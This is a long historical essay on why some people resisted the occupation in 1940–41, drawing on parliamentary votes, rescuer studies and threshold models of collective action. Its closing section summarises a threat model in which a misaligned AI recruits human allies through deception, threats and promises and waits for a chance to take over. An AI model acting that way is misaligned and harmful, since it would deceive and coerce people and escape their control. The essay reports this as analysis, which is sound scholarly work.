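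Emmanuel d'Astier de la Vigerie, a former naval officer who founded the southern movement Libération, offered a different explanation. In Marcel Ophuls's documentary *The Sorrow and the Pity*, filmed in 1969, he said that only misfits could have joined the resistance. He may have been thinking of himself, since he was, in Kedward's words, "the black sheep of his aristocratic family". His remark describes a kind of person more than a reason. Kedward's interviews do not support it as a general rule, since the people he interviewed included civil servants and union officials who fitted well into their surroundings. Frenay's excellent army record also counts against it.

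Later in the war, even a motive as simple as fear could lead people to opposite sides. In late 1942 Vichy began conscripting workers for Germany. *In Defense of Fiction* (Jankowski 1991), a study of resisters and collaborators in southern France, shows that fear of this conscription brought recruits to both the armed bands hiding in the hills and the Milice, the Vichy militia that hunted them. One man said he had joined the Milice to avoid going to Germany because his widowed mother, wife, baby and other relatives lived on his earnings.

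### Reasons given after victory

After the Liberation, former supporters of Pétain had good reasons to present their pasts differently. Peschanski and Douzou explain that it had become shameful to have trusted him and an additional merit to have seen through him early. Marie Granet and Henri Michel's 1957 history of Combat gives Frenay an inner monologue, set in July 1940, in which he already understands what Vichy really was, but the papers he was publishing a year later contradict this.

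Frenay said in 1971 that his resistance had begun at the Centre d'Études Germaniques in Strasbourg, where he had studied Nazism before the war. That could well be true, since he knew more about Nazism than most officers did. But this explanation leaves out that he spent his first year of resistance defending Pétain.

Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a founder of the underground paper *Liberté*, is harder to judge. In its first issue, of 25 November 1940, *Liberté* praised the "great work of national renovation" to which Marshal Pétain was calling the country. In his memoirs, published in 1988, Teitgen said that this had been a tactic, because an attack on Pétain would have outraged readers who revered him. Pétain was popular enough to make this plausible. But many other resisters sincerely praised him in 1940, and Teitgen had a motive to deny that the paper's praise was sincere.

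Colonel Georges Groussard's account is easier to judge. After the war he claimed that the Centre d'information et d'études, which he had set up under Vichy in August 1940, had been preparing for resistance. Peschanski and Douzou found that its intelligence service had worked against communists, Freemasons and Jews, and that in October 1940 Groussard had ordered an investigation of General Cochet. He did make contact with one of de Gaulle's agents at the end of that year, but his organisation was essentially a political police force.

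Many of de Gaulle's followers recalled that reading *Mein Kampf* had shown them what Hitler intended. Alain Gayet, who left for England at 17 or 18, said "it was enough to read" it. Few French people could have read the whole book, because Hitler had won a lawsuit against the publisher of the 1934 French translation, and the version published with his approval in 1938 was about half as long. Philippe Ragueneau, a student in 1940, remembered that people knew nothing of the massacres or the camps and had not yet learned how much harm Nazism did. Some people saw the danger early. In 1935 Génin wrote a paper on German imports of raw materials and concluded from the figures that Hitler was preparing for war.

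Some early resisters left no later account of their reasons. Finnemore cites Henri Michel's finding that personal testimonies by communists were rare, partly because the party forbade members to express a personal point of view. Many foreign resisters left France, and others who stayed kept quiet during the Cold War because the authorities suspected foreign communists of subversion. The reasons historians can quote therefore probably under-represent exiles and veterans of the Spanish Civil War.

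Letters, diaries and leaflets of 1940–41 are better evidence because their writers did not know who would win. Félix Broche, who raised a battalion in France's Pacific colonies, could only tell his wife that the future would prove who was right. But these sources have faults too. Béon was justifying himself to a wife he had left with two children, and the editors of illegal papers wrote what they hoped would win readers. Many of the private letters historians quote survive because the writer became famous or died, and his family kept them. People who hesitated for a year and then distributed a few newspapers are much less likely to have left a letter explaining why.

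## What set the early resisters apart from people who did nothing?

The reasons resisters gave cannot explain why their neighbours did nothing, because many of those neighbours were also patriots, Christians or anti-fascists. Finding out what set resisters apart requires comparing them with people who had the same chance to act but did not. Very few researchers have done this for 1940 and 1941. The best study covers the French parliament's vote of July 1940. Most of the others compare people who hid Jews with people who did not, but hiding Jews was a different act and mostly happened later in the war.

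### De Gaulle's followers and the medal holders

Thousands of people joined de Gaulle in 1940. Muracciole (2009) calls them "the other Resistance" in the subtitle of his history of the movement, *Les Français libres*. Describing these volunteers is easier than explaining how they differed from everyone else, because most French people had no practical way of joining them. The volunteers were mainly servicemen already in Britain, men with boats on the Breton coast, and soldiers and officials in the colonies. Even if chance alone had decided which people in these groups joined, the volunteers would have been younger than the French population and included a higher proportion of men and Bretons.

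A fairer comparison is between the volunteers and the men in the same English camps who went home. Among the soldiers back from Norway, the Foreign Legion's men stayed to fight far more often than the others. A man's unit evidently mattered a great deal, but the two groups differed in too many ways for us to tell why.

The Musée de l'ordre de la Libération is building a statistical profile of people who received the Resistance Medal, which de Gaulle created in 1943. By late 2024 the profile covered 4,680 of the 64,912 holders, or 7.2 per cent, with details of their family status, work and resistance careers. Its stated aims do not include a comparison with people who did not resist. If many holders turned out to be railway workers, for example, that might mean that railway workers were unusually brave, or only that their jobs let them carry things across the country. The medal also rewarded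 acts at any point in the occupation, so the profile mixes early resisters with people who joined in 1944.

### Who voted no in July 1940

The official journal printed every member's vote on Pétain's full powers, so researchers know who voted yes as well as who voted no. A standard dictionary has biographies of all 847 members of parliament. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2023) used these sources in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy* to ask whether members from political families voted differently from the rest.

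They grouped the families by founder. A family counted as pro-democratic if its founder had opposed one of France's kings or Bonapartist emperors, or had belonged to a party that supported a republic. Families founded by monarchists, Bonapartists, conservatives or politicians without a party formed a separate group. The table counts the 20 members who abstained as taking part.

| Family background | Took part | Voted no | Share |
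|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-democratic political family | 57 | 12 | 21% |
| Other political family | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| No political family | 561 | 64 | 11% |

Members from pro-democratic families were nearly twice as likely to vote no as members with no political family, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. The gap widened to 15.1 points when Lacroix and colleagues adjusted for age, occupation, education, political leaning and home region.

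They also compared pairs of members who were alike in most other respects. Paul Giacobbi and François Piétri were both lawyers from the same part of Corsica, and they entered politics within two years of each other. Giacobbi's father had been a deputy and senator under the Third Republic, while Piétri's forebears included two senators of Napoleon III's empire. Giacobbi voted no and later joined the resistance. Piétri voted yes and became Vichy's ambassador in Madrid.

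Freemasons, veterans of the First World War, members of the left and centre, and members whose constituencies the Germans had occupied were also more likely to vote no. Older members were slightly more likely to do so and civil servants slightly less, but the evidence for both is weak. The result for Freemasons is hard to interpret because they could have talked to one another before the vote and also knew that Pétain's supporters were attacking them.

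Lacroix and colleagues conclude that heirs of republican families opposed Pétain because they had absorbed a commitment to democracy at home. Self-interest is another possible motive, since a family name wins votes only where there are elections. But the heirs were no less likely than other members of parliament to obtain a post under Vichy, so they do not seem to have had worse prospects there. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to join the resistance later, though this estimate is less certain than the one for the vote.

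The family effect was weaker among heirs who spoke often in parliament, and disappeared among those who had held an office such as vice-chairman of a chamber. It was stronger among those who had served for a long time on their local departmental council, or whose family's founder had belonged to a farmers' or workers' association. Lacroix and colleagues suggest that ties to other members drew people towards the majority, while ties at home helped them to resist it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from dividing 57 people into still smaller groups.

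The main result also depends on only five or six votes. Twelve heirs voted no; at the rate of members without a political family, six or seven would have. Most heirs of democratic families did not vote no, and four in five of all the members who voted no had no political family. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, whom Lacroix and colleagues quote, came from a republican family and called France's institutions a "sacred legacy" from his fathers, but he served as Vichy's foreign minister that winter.

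Voting no in parliament was also only a refusal, and 178 members took no part in the vote. Some were dead, in the army or in German camps, and others could not reach Vichy. Lacroix and colleagues found that allowing for absence did not change their results, but members of parliament were unlike most French people. They were used to speaking against a majority, and each was asked directly to decide.

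### Pétain's old soldiers

Service under Pétain in the First World War may also have influenced how people behaved in 1940. As Lacroix and colleagues report, the economist Julia Cagé and her co-authors argued in 2020 that soldiers who had fought under his command, as many did at Verdun, were more likely to support his regime. Soldiers do not choose their generals, so if men who happened to serve under Pétain later behaved differently from other veterans, their earlier beliefs are a less likely explanation than they would be for, say, members of a political party.

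Lacroix and colleagues tested the idea on parliament by looking up the military records of its 397 veterans. They tried several definitions of service under Pétain and several ways of handling missing records. In most versions of the test, his former soldiers were at least as likely as other members to vote no. Only one version suggested, weakly, that they were less likely to.

Both findings could be true. A few hundred politicians who had spent years judging ministers may have been less impressed by an old commander than ordinary veterans were. Cagé and her co-authors are also explaining who supported Vichy, and a man with no personal bond to Pétain could still do nothing.

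### Antisemites in the Resistance

Political beliefs did not always determine who resisted. The historian Simon Epstein has collected cases of pre-war anti-racists who became collaborators and antisemites who joined the Resistance. Pacifism may explain some of the anti-racists' choices, because a person who hated war above all could welcome the armistice and then defend the policy that followed from it. An antisemite who hated Germany could join the Resistance without changing his mind about Jews.

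The early admiration of Captain Frenay, the founder of Combat, for Pétain caused a public quarrel in 1989. *Résistance et antiracisme* recounts how Daniel Cordier, in the preface to his biography of the resistance leader Jean Moulin, cited the manifesto of Frenay's movement to argue that Frenay had at first shared some ideas with Vichy. The claim offended people because by then many in France expected resisters to have been right about everything.

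Some resisters' beliefs changed completely during the war. *Engagement et conversion politique en conjoncture critique* (Raynaud 2017), a sociology thesis, follows Emmanuel d'Astier, the founder of Libération in the south, from the monarchist and antisemitic Action française in the 1930s to the Communist Party at the Liberation. His politics in 1945 are therefore poor evidence of what he believed when he started resisting in 1940.

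Such cases show that politics did not determine what a person did, but they cannot show how often people acted against their politics, because a historian looking for surprising careers will find them. The parliamentary vote is better evidence of this. Members of the left and centre refused more often than those of the right, but most of them still voted for Pétain.

### People who hid Jews

There is far more comparative research on people who helped Jews than on early resisters. Most of this help came after the deportations began in 1942. Helpers did not need to expect an Allied victory, and many had to keep a person fed and hidden for years, whereas someone distributing a leaflet could stop the next day. The research is still useful here because helping Jews and early resistance were both secret, dangerous and rare, and because some researchers also interviewed people who had done nothing.

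The best-known study is *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by the sociologist Samuel Oliner and the educationalist Pearl Oliner. According to Kirkus Reviews, they interviewed people from eight countries: 406 rescuers, 150 survivors whom rescuers had helped, and 126 people who had done little or nothing. On average, the rescuers came from close-knit families, and their parents had taught them that they must help others. The Oliners also found that rescuers had a stronger sense of social responsibility and more sympathy for people in pain.

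The interviews took place about forty years after the events. People who risked their lives for strangers may remember kinder parents and different childhood lessons than bystanders do. The online essay *Research*, by a self-described non-expert, makes this objection well. Two children of the same parents could recall being taught "help people in trouble" or "stay out of trouble" depending on what each did later.

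### A personality test fifty years later

Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, chose their comparison groups more carefully. They asked survivors in North America to name rescuers who had not yet been honoured or interviewed, because they thought public praise might have changed how people saw themselves. Eighty rescuers took part. The researchers also found 73 bystanders who had lived close to the rescuers during the war, often next door, and had offered no help even if asked. They added 43 people from similar places who had emigrated before the war and so never faced the choice.

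All 196 participants answered questionnaires on traits such as independence, willingness to take risks, empathy and tolerance. From these scores alone, Midlarsky and colleagues correctly classified 93.1 per cent of people as rescuers or non-rescuers. The bystanders and the emigrants scored much alike, which suggests that the rescuers were the unusual group, rather than the bystanders.

This is the strongest statistical support for the idea that resisters were a special kind of person, but the study has serious weaknesses. The interviews took place in 1991, when the rescuers were about 73 on average, and hiding someone for several years may well have made them more independent or more confident. Midlarsky and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of wartime personality. They also included only rescuers who had expected no reward, which selected for altruism before they tested for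 it. The bystanders were younger too. They would have been about 19 on average in 1941, compared with 23 for the rescuers, and many of them probably lived in homes where someone else decided who could stay.

Even if the rescuers had scored the same in 1941, nobody could have used the test to find them. Four in ten people in the study were rescuers, but in occupied Europe, by the Oliners' estimate, only about one person in 200 was. At that rate, a group of 10,000 people would include about 50 rescuers. If the test misclassified 7 per cent of rescuers and 7 per cent of everyone else, it would pick out about 46 rescuers and nearly 700 people who never helped anyone. About 15 of every 16 people it picked would not be rescuers. Rescuers and bystanders can therefore differ greatly in character on average even when it is almost impossible to say in advance who will act.

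### Being asked

Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalyzed data from the Oliners' institute to find out what had happened to people just before they helped. They report in *The importance of being asked* (2000) that a direct request made people much more likely to help, and that few of those asked refused.

A request gave people who were willing to help, but had no idea how to begin, a way to start. It was also dangerous, since the person asking might be an informer. *Altruism*, an earlier working paper by Varese and Yaish, explains that helpers dealt with this by accepting people they knew or people sent by a trusted go-between. The Musée de l'Homme network had recruited in the same way, but an informer still got in.

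In the working paper, Varese and Yaish suggested that many more people might have helped if someone had asked them. The published article gives a reason to doubt this. A refusal could endanger Jews in hiding, so they probably approached people who had already shown some sympathy. In that case, people agreed so often partly because fugitives judged well whom to ask, and those who were never approached would have refused more often if asked. People who refused may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer.

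A fair test of what set helpers apart would need requests for help that reached people more or less at random. The case of the bomber that came down off Saint-Efflam in 1941 comes close. The pilot approached a girl of about 15 because she had come to the beach to look at the aircraft, and she fetched her sister, who spoke some English. Chance mattered less further along the airmen's route. According to Andrieu, the farmers at Langoat who took them in had already sheltered two British soldiers for nearly a year, and the women in Nantes were already hiding Poles. The girl's case can't show how often people agreed when asked, because it is a single case and is known because she said yes.

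A person could also act both from conviction and because someone asked for help. *Resolute heroes* (2005) opens with Jean Kowalyk, a seamstress in a Ukrainian village who watched guards beat forced labourers and thought of the commandment to love others. Later, a Jewish doctor her family knew knocked on her door and begged for help on his knees. She hid him and several others behind a false wall until the end of the war. The beatings had already troubled her because of her faith, but she started hiding people after he asked.

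### Religious minorities in the Netherlands

Robert Braun avoided the problem of memory by studying where Jews survived. In his article *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, he mapped 93 per cent of Dutch Jews and the churches around them. Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a church of the local religious minority, which meant a Catholic church in mainly Protestant regions and a Protestant church in Catholic ones.

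The design separates the effect of a church's teaching from that of its local position, because the same denomination was a majority in one province and a minority in another. According to a scholarly review of *Protectors of Pluralism*, the book that grew out of the article, local position mattered much more than the content of the faith. Braun gives two explanations in the book. Members of a minority church were more committed and kept more to themselves, so they could set up a secret organisation more easily, and their leaders sympathised with another group under attack.

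Braun compared places, so he cannot show that any particular Catholic or Protestant behaved differently. A Jewish family near a minority church might have found shelter with a neighbour who never attended it, and religiously mixed districts may have differed from others in ways he did not measure. But his evidence does not depend on people's accounts of their own goodness, and it agrees with other work on local conditions. Fulbrook (2026), in a lecture on survival across Europe, also emphasised local power structures and people's sense of community.

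Norway's state church was a majority church, and it did little to help the Jews in time. Its size made open refusal possible but, if Braun is right, gave it no particular advantage in hiding people.

### Rare people, or ordinary people in rare positions?

Opportunity made it easier for some people to act, but it does not fully explain who did. In Brittany in 1941, medical staff and garage owners had special permits to drive, and in Andrieu's account a physiotherapist or a garage owner drove the airmen part of the way. Most permit holders, though, were presumably not hiding anyone. Similarly, only a few of the people who came to look at the bomber are known to have helped its crew.

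Beliefs and upbringing shifted the odds modestly. Descent from a republican political family had the clearest measured effect: it roughly doubled the chance of a no vote, but only to about one in five. Belonging to a trusted circle and being asked probably had larger effects, but people who were in such circles, or whom others thought safe to approach, may have been more willing to begin with. No study of the period completely separates these effects from prior willingness.

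Character is the hardest of these to judge, partly because acting could change it. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* describes an "upward curve of risk" in which someone might first carry food into a ghetto and then, years later, shelter a fugitive. *Research* retells the case of a carpenter named Jonas, who at first meant to save one Jewish child. He then dug hiding places by a river and went to the crossroads to look for more people, until twelve were living with him. An interviewer who met him afterwards would have seen his extraordinary initiative, but might not have been able to tell how much of it he had at the start.

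Studies also disagree about whether rescuers were outsiders. Perry London's early study of a small number of Christians who had helped Jews flee found that they felt marginal to society. Yad Vashem says most rescuers were well integrated before the war and became isolated later, because they had a secret to keep. D'Astier's remark that only misfits could have joined the resistance fits London's finding, but the larger body of evidence supports Yad Vashem's account.

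*Research* concludes that rescuers were ordinary people who happened to face a personal choice. That goes too far, because the people who faced that choice were probably not a random sample, and some of their neighbours refused. But Ignatieff (2023) warns in Project Syndicate that, after decades of admitting how few people resisted, Europeans risk treating resistance as something only saints would choose. The evidence largely supports him. Most people who joined a group or sheltered a fugitive seem to have been ordinary people, somewhat more willing than average, who were approached by someone they trusted.

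That description fits the first resisters of 1940 less well, because there was often nobody to approach them. Michelet put his leaflets in letterboxes before de Gaulle had spoken, and IJzerdraat wrote his chain letter on the day the Dutch army surrendered. Agnès Humbert and Jean Cassou both worked in Paris museums, but she was the one who approached him. People who start something without being asked may well be rarer than people who join, but the rescuer studies mostly describe joiners, and no one has compared a group of founders with similar people who started nothing.

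## Did it make sense to resist a side that seemed sure to win?

Before he left Dahomey to join de Gaulle in 1940, the army doctor Raoul Béon wondered whether one more man could make any difference. In *Mechanisms and Process*, a chapter of a book on resistance in Eastern Europe, Petersen (2001) similarly asks why anyone would accept even a small risk for an act that has almost no effect on any outcome. People who thought Germany had already won seemed to have even less reason to take the risk.

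### A simple formula

Social scientists often write such a choice as a comparison of gains and costs. A person should act if

P × B + D > C

P is the chance that this one person's act changes the outcome, and B is what that change is worth to them. D is what the act is worth to them regardless of the outcome, for example in self-respect. C is the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its likelihood. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook used the same terms in 1968 to explain why people vote even though a single vote, too, almost never decides an election.

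Suppose a woman is thinking of distributing an illegal newspaper in 1941. She values her life at 1,000 points and the liberation of her country at a million. Her chance of dying for it is one in 20, close to the rough figure of one in 18 for Belgium's clandestine press. If Germany wins, she will live as a marked woman, a loss of 20 points. If Germany loses, she can expect honour and perhaps a better job, a gain of 30. Apart from the risk of death, these figures are invented.

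| | German victory 90% likely | German victory 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she changes the outcome (P) | 1 in a million | 5 in a million |
| P × B | 1 | 5 |
| Risk of death | 50 | 50 |
| Punishment if Germany wins | 18 | 6 |
| Reward if Germany loses | −3 | −21 |
| Total cost (C) | 65 | 35 |
| D must be more than | 64 | 30 |

The better outlook reduces the D she needs by 34 points. A lower C accounts for 30 of those and a higher P × B for only four, even though in the table she is five times as likely to change the result. P would be tiny again if the Allies were certain to win, because she couldn't change that result either. For someone like her, the expected winner matters mainly because the winner will decide who is punished and rewarded.

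The 80 members of parliament who voted against Pétain received a silver medal in 1945, according to Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940*, but they could hardly have counted on it when they voted.

The result is different for someone who cares a great deal about strangers. If she valued freedom for each of 40 million French people at 100 points, B would be four billion, and even a one in a million chance would be worth 4,000 points, far more than C. The risk would be worthwhile unless P fell below about one in 60 million. Few people care this much about strangers, but those who do have a reason to act even when they are very unlikely to succeed.

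P was also much larger for some people. Félix Éboué, the governor of Chad, could bring a whole colony over to de Gaulle. The sisters at Saint-Efflam could strongly influence whether the Germans caught three airmen that night, even though they could not affect the war.

### Four kinds of early resister

Some early resisters expected Germany to lose. Others acted from duty and were prepared to do so even in a lost war. Some were defending something close to home that mattered to them however the war went, and some did not weigh the odds at all. Most fit more than one of these descriptions, so a single case can only show how well each one fits.

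Like de Gaulle, Major René Génin expected the empires and America to keep the war going. This forecast lowers C, but it is a weaker reason to act than it looks, because a Frenchman who was sure that American factories would win could have waited at home. Génin's forecast removed an objection to fighting. His remark that he would much rather die French than live German, which belongs under D, comes closer to explaining why he fought.

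Edmond Michelet, the businessman from Brive, is the resister who most plausibly acted from duty, since Péguy's rule against surrender applies even if P is zero. But his leaflet of 17 June does not prove that he expected to lose. He may have hoped for a reversal, and nobody yet knew the penalty for a leaflet. He kept resisting after the penalties became clear, but by then the outlook had also improved.

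Norwegian teachers such as Haakon Holmboe, who in the autumn of 1940 were discussing the prospect of decades of German rule, had something local to defend. A single teacher could not shorten the occupation but had a great deal of control over one classroom, so P, the chance of making a difference, was not tiny. B, the benefit of success, also grew with the expected length of the occupation, because more children would pass through the schools under it. A teacher who thought Germany had won therefore had a stronger reason to refuse its propaganda. However, the evidence from that autumn is thin.

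Agnès Humbert acted to keep herself sane and did not expect to be caught. She evidently did not calculate the risk to herself, or badly miscalculated it, but her doubts about passing on maps show that she could weigh consequences. Petersen allows for people like her when he suggests that the first step out of neutrality may involve no calculation.

By the formula, resisting made sense in 1940 for anyone with a strong enough D or an achievable goal. A person who cared only that Germany lost, not about their own part in it, was better off waiting. Setting aside the rewards, that would still have been true in 1944.

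### What people do when they watch each other

The formula takes C as given, but the danger to each person usually depends on how many others act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) builds a theory on this. Its main example is a riot, where the police are less likely to catch any one person as the crowd grows. A person joins once the benefits of joining exceed the costs, and that person's threshold is the number or share of others who must have joined before this happens.

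Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Then he changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows, because nobody has a threshold of 1. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

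Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has joined, F(r) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops where F(r) = r. Even when thresholds follow a bell curve, a small change in their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread, can greatly change the result. Suppose the average threshold among 100 people is 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the process stops at about four people, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins.

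No colleague followed Paul Didier when he refused the oath to Pétain, but nearly all the policemen of Kristiansand followed their chief when he resigned. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals are like from what a group does, so this difference is not enough to show that the judges were cowards and the policemen were brave. At least three of the judges who swore the oath were already in the resistance, and a chief's example probably influences people more than an ordinary colleague's.

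Real groups may be less fragile than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. If the person who normally waits for two others sometimes acts after seeing one, the action can spread even though nobody has a threshold of 1.

### Hidden opinions and first movers

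People can respond only to what they see others do, and under an occupation they see little. The economist Timur Kuran, who wrote about the revolutions of 1989, uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a view one does not hold. In his account, each person weighs the penalties for honesty against the discomfort of hiding what they think. When most people hide their views, each overestimates support for the regime. A government can then look secure until a small event leads a few people to speak, which makes it safer for others, and almost everyone is surprised by how fast the government falls. Granovetter had noticed a similar problem and borrowed Robert Merton's term "pluralistic ignorance" for it. Enough people may already have acted to meet someone's threshold, but that person does not know it and does nothing.

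Something like this happened in the Utrecht police in 1943, when the number of open objectors grew from six to about 180 within a day. Most of them soon gave way, so many of the hidden objections were not firm. Kuran's theory can explain why open compliance overstates support for an occupier, but it doesn't follow that everyone who privately disapproved would have acted if they had known how many others disapproved.

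Norway's teachers avoided the problem of going first by agreeing to send identical letters on the same day. Elsewhere, people had to judge from small signs roughly how many others would take a risk, and how large a risk they would take. Petersen lists some of these signs from Eastern Europe, such as writing graffiti, singing nationalist songs on a bus or accepting an illegal leaflet. Such acts were informative because they carried some risk and other people could see them. The first underground papers and Humbert's inscriptions on banknotes gave the same kind of information, though far fewer people saw them.

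In another chapter, *Fanatics and First Actors*, Petersen describes the people who give the first sign. They have thresholds of 0 per cent, meaning that they act when there is nothing yet to help them judge the risk. He thinks their influence is far out of proportion to their numbers, and gives the example of the few hecklers at the last rally of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. He also admits that they are a basic problem for his book, which explains resistance mainly through ordinary people's sensitivity to risk. The case of IJzerdraat, who wrote his chain letter on the day of the Dutch surrender, is hard to explain for the same reason.

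The first people to resist in 1940 and 1941 did not usually set off a mass movement. The Amsterdam strike came closest, and the Germans ended it in two days. Granovetter's example suggests that a brave first act might not spread if no one nearby is willing to join after only one or two others have acted.

### How the deputies of July 1940 decided

Parliament's vote for Pétain is a good case for studying how people watch each other, because the members were together and knew that their votes would be public. *Ruling Oneself Out* (Ermakoff, 2008) compares it with the German parliament's vote of March 1933 that let Hitler rule by decree. Ermakoff argues that the members mostly aligned themselves with one another. He finds the usual explanations, that they were afraid, misjudged what would follow, or secretly agreed, incomplete or misleading.

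*Abdication and political collapse*, published in Politika, sets out the German evidence. The Social Democrats had more to fear from Nazi violence than the Catholic Centre Party did, yet all 94 who were present voted against Hitler, while the Centre Party voted for him. Fear alone cannot explain the difference. The Centre Party had not been fooled either, since its leaders had been warning about a Nazi dictatorship for weeks. Its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, told his colleagues that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone, and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized".

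Ermakoff describes two ways a group like this can reach agreement. In a cascade, a few members commit publicly, which leads others to follow, much as in Granovetter's square. If nobody has committed publicly yet, members try to guess what the group will do from private conversations or from the likely effect of some public event. In both cases most members are waiting for one another, though a few act without regard for the rest, and the group could still decide either way.

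At Vichy, Senator Pierre de Chambrun was one of those few. According to a Sénat exhibition, he was the only senator to oppose revising the constitution on 9 July 1940, and he voted no again the next day. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that a group of 27 around the deputy Vincent Badie was better organised, but was not allowed to speak and had to canvass in the corridors. A speech from the platform would have shown every undecided member that at least 27 colleagues were against. It would probably have added to the 80 who voted no, though it might not have changed the result, since the majority was nearly 500.

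In *Orphans of the Republic*, Wieviorka gives more credit to the members' own judgement, arguing that most of them made a considered decision to vote for Pétain. He told the medical newspaper that some of these voters expected Pétain, the victor of Verdun, to trick the Germans and prepare for revenge, while others expected him to accept defeat and secure France a place in the new Europe.

The two historical accounts can be reconciled. A deputy could have had reasons to trust Pétain and still have voted differently if his friends had. It is hard to know how many deputies this describes, because much of the evidence comes from what they said later, when it was more comfortable to say they had followed others than that they had believed in Pétain.

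### Warming to the likely winner

People may also come to dislike an outcome less when they expect it. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested this in two experiments.

For the first, they approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read one of five supposed expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, with a tie in the middle. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

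Republicans rated Bush higher when they had read that he was likely to win, and rated Gore higher when they had read that Gore was likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower when the forecast was worse for him. They also rated Bush slightly higher when the forecast was better for him, but that result could be due to chance. The forecast made no clear difference to people who supported neither party.

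An election forecast also tells people what most voters want, so some of them may have been following the majority. The second experiment ruled out this explanation. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees might change tuition fees over the next three years. The change was an increase or a decrease, very large or very small, and 20, 50 or 80 per cent likely. Students preferred paying less, but they rated a large change as more desirable the likelier it was, even if it was an increase. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes.

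Three later field studies suggest that the effect grows once the change happens. In one, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably after it came into force.

If the same thing happened in occupied Europe, an expected German victory would have reduced people's wish to resist as well as making resistance more dangerous. A smaller B would hardly matter, since the formula multiplies it by a tiny P. But a person who has begun to see some good in the new order will also see less worth in opposing it, so D falls. This may partly explain why many people who disliked the Germans found merits in Pétain's programme in the summer of 1940.

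This applies a study of tuition fees to a very different situation. The people surveyed in California had not lost a war, and they only marked numbers on a scale. The experiments also make the early resisters harder to explain, because the effect appeared only in people who cared about the outcome, and few people cared more than the resisters did. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always adapt to unwelcome realities and that rebellions happen, though rarely. They suggest that severe deprivation may limit the effect, but they did not test this.

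### Can such a model ever be wrong?

The obvious objection to these models is that they can explain anything after the event. If Michelet distributed leaflets, his D must have been high, and if his neighbour did not, hers must have been low. Likewise, a crowd that joins a strike must have had thresholds close together, and one that does not must have had a gap between them. The objection matters beyond the 1940s, because models of this kind became a popular way to explain the Arab Spring, as Slee (2012) notes in a critical essay, *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*.

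Granovetter calls it "tautological" to work out people's thresholds from the order in which they joined, because this only redescribes what happened. He proposes learning in one place what kind of person has a low threshold, and then using that to predict what will happen somewhere else.

A researcher named Dozier tried this in 1977 with records showing when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were far better than those from standard methods, and many were almost exactly right. When they explained less than half, the standard methods did better. Granovetter cautions that some of Dozier's information dated from after the women had decided.

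The theory would also be of little use if almost everyone's threshold were 0 or 100 per cent, because then hardly anyone would be responding to other people. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. The Amsterdam strikers may likewise have been reacting to the round-ups rather than to one another. But the city's workmen and office staff had the same news and responded differently, which suggests that the example of those around them also mattered.

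The best answer to the objection is that a few thresholds and motives from 1940 were recorded before the decision. The Leiden professors had set a threshold of 25, and they signed the "Aryan declaration" when they fell short of it, as a threshold model predicts. The family histories of French members of parliament also existed before the vote, and an inherited attachment to the republic, a reasonable stand-in for D, made a no vote more likely. So D is more than a name given afterwards to whatever people did, although family history leaves most of the vote unexplained.

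The objection still applies to the people who started things. Dozier studied hundreds of women making the same choice in similar villages. But Michelet and IJzerdraat each began alone, in circumstances nobody else shared, and no one had measured anything about them beforehand. Saying that their thresholds were zero restates the fact that they went first without explaining it.

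## How far does the comparison with a hostile AI hold?

The formula for when resistance makes sense can also apply when the expected winner is not human. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have imagined a conflict in which many people expect to lose to a *misaligned AI*, a system that pursues goals its makers and users do not share. These writers mostly ask whether such a system could take over the world. Their answers depend partly on which side people take, because in most of their scenarios the AI needs some people to help it or at least stay out of its way.

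### Where the comparison comes from

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity if they turned on it. He left aside why they might. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first system as capable as a person could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would have no bodies or property, so they would want human allies. Karnofsky expected them to use deception and threats, but also "genuine promises". They could truthfully tell people that AIs would probably end up in charge and would then treat their helpers better.

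General Nedić had offered to govern occupied Serbia because he had a similar expectation. Karnofsky did not draw this parallel. He compared the AIs to rebels in a civil war, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together.

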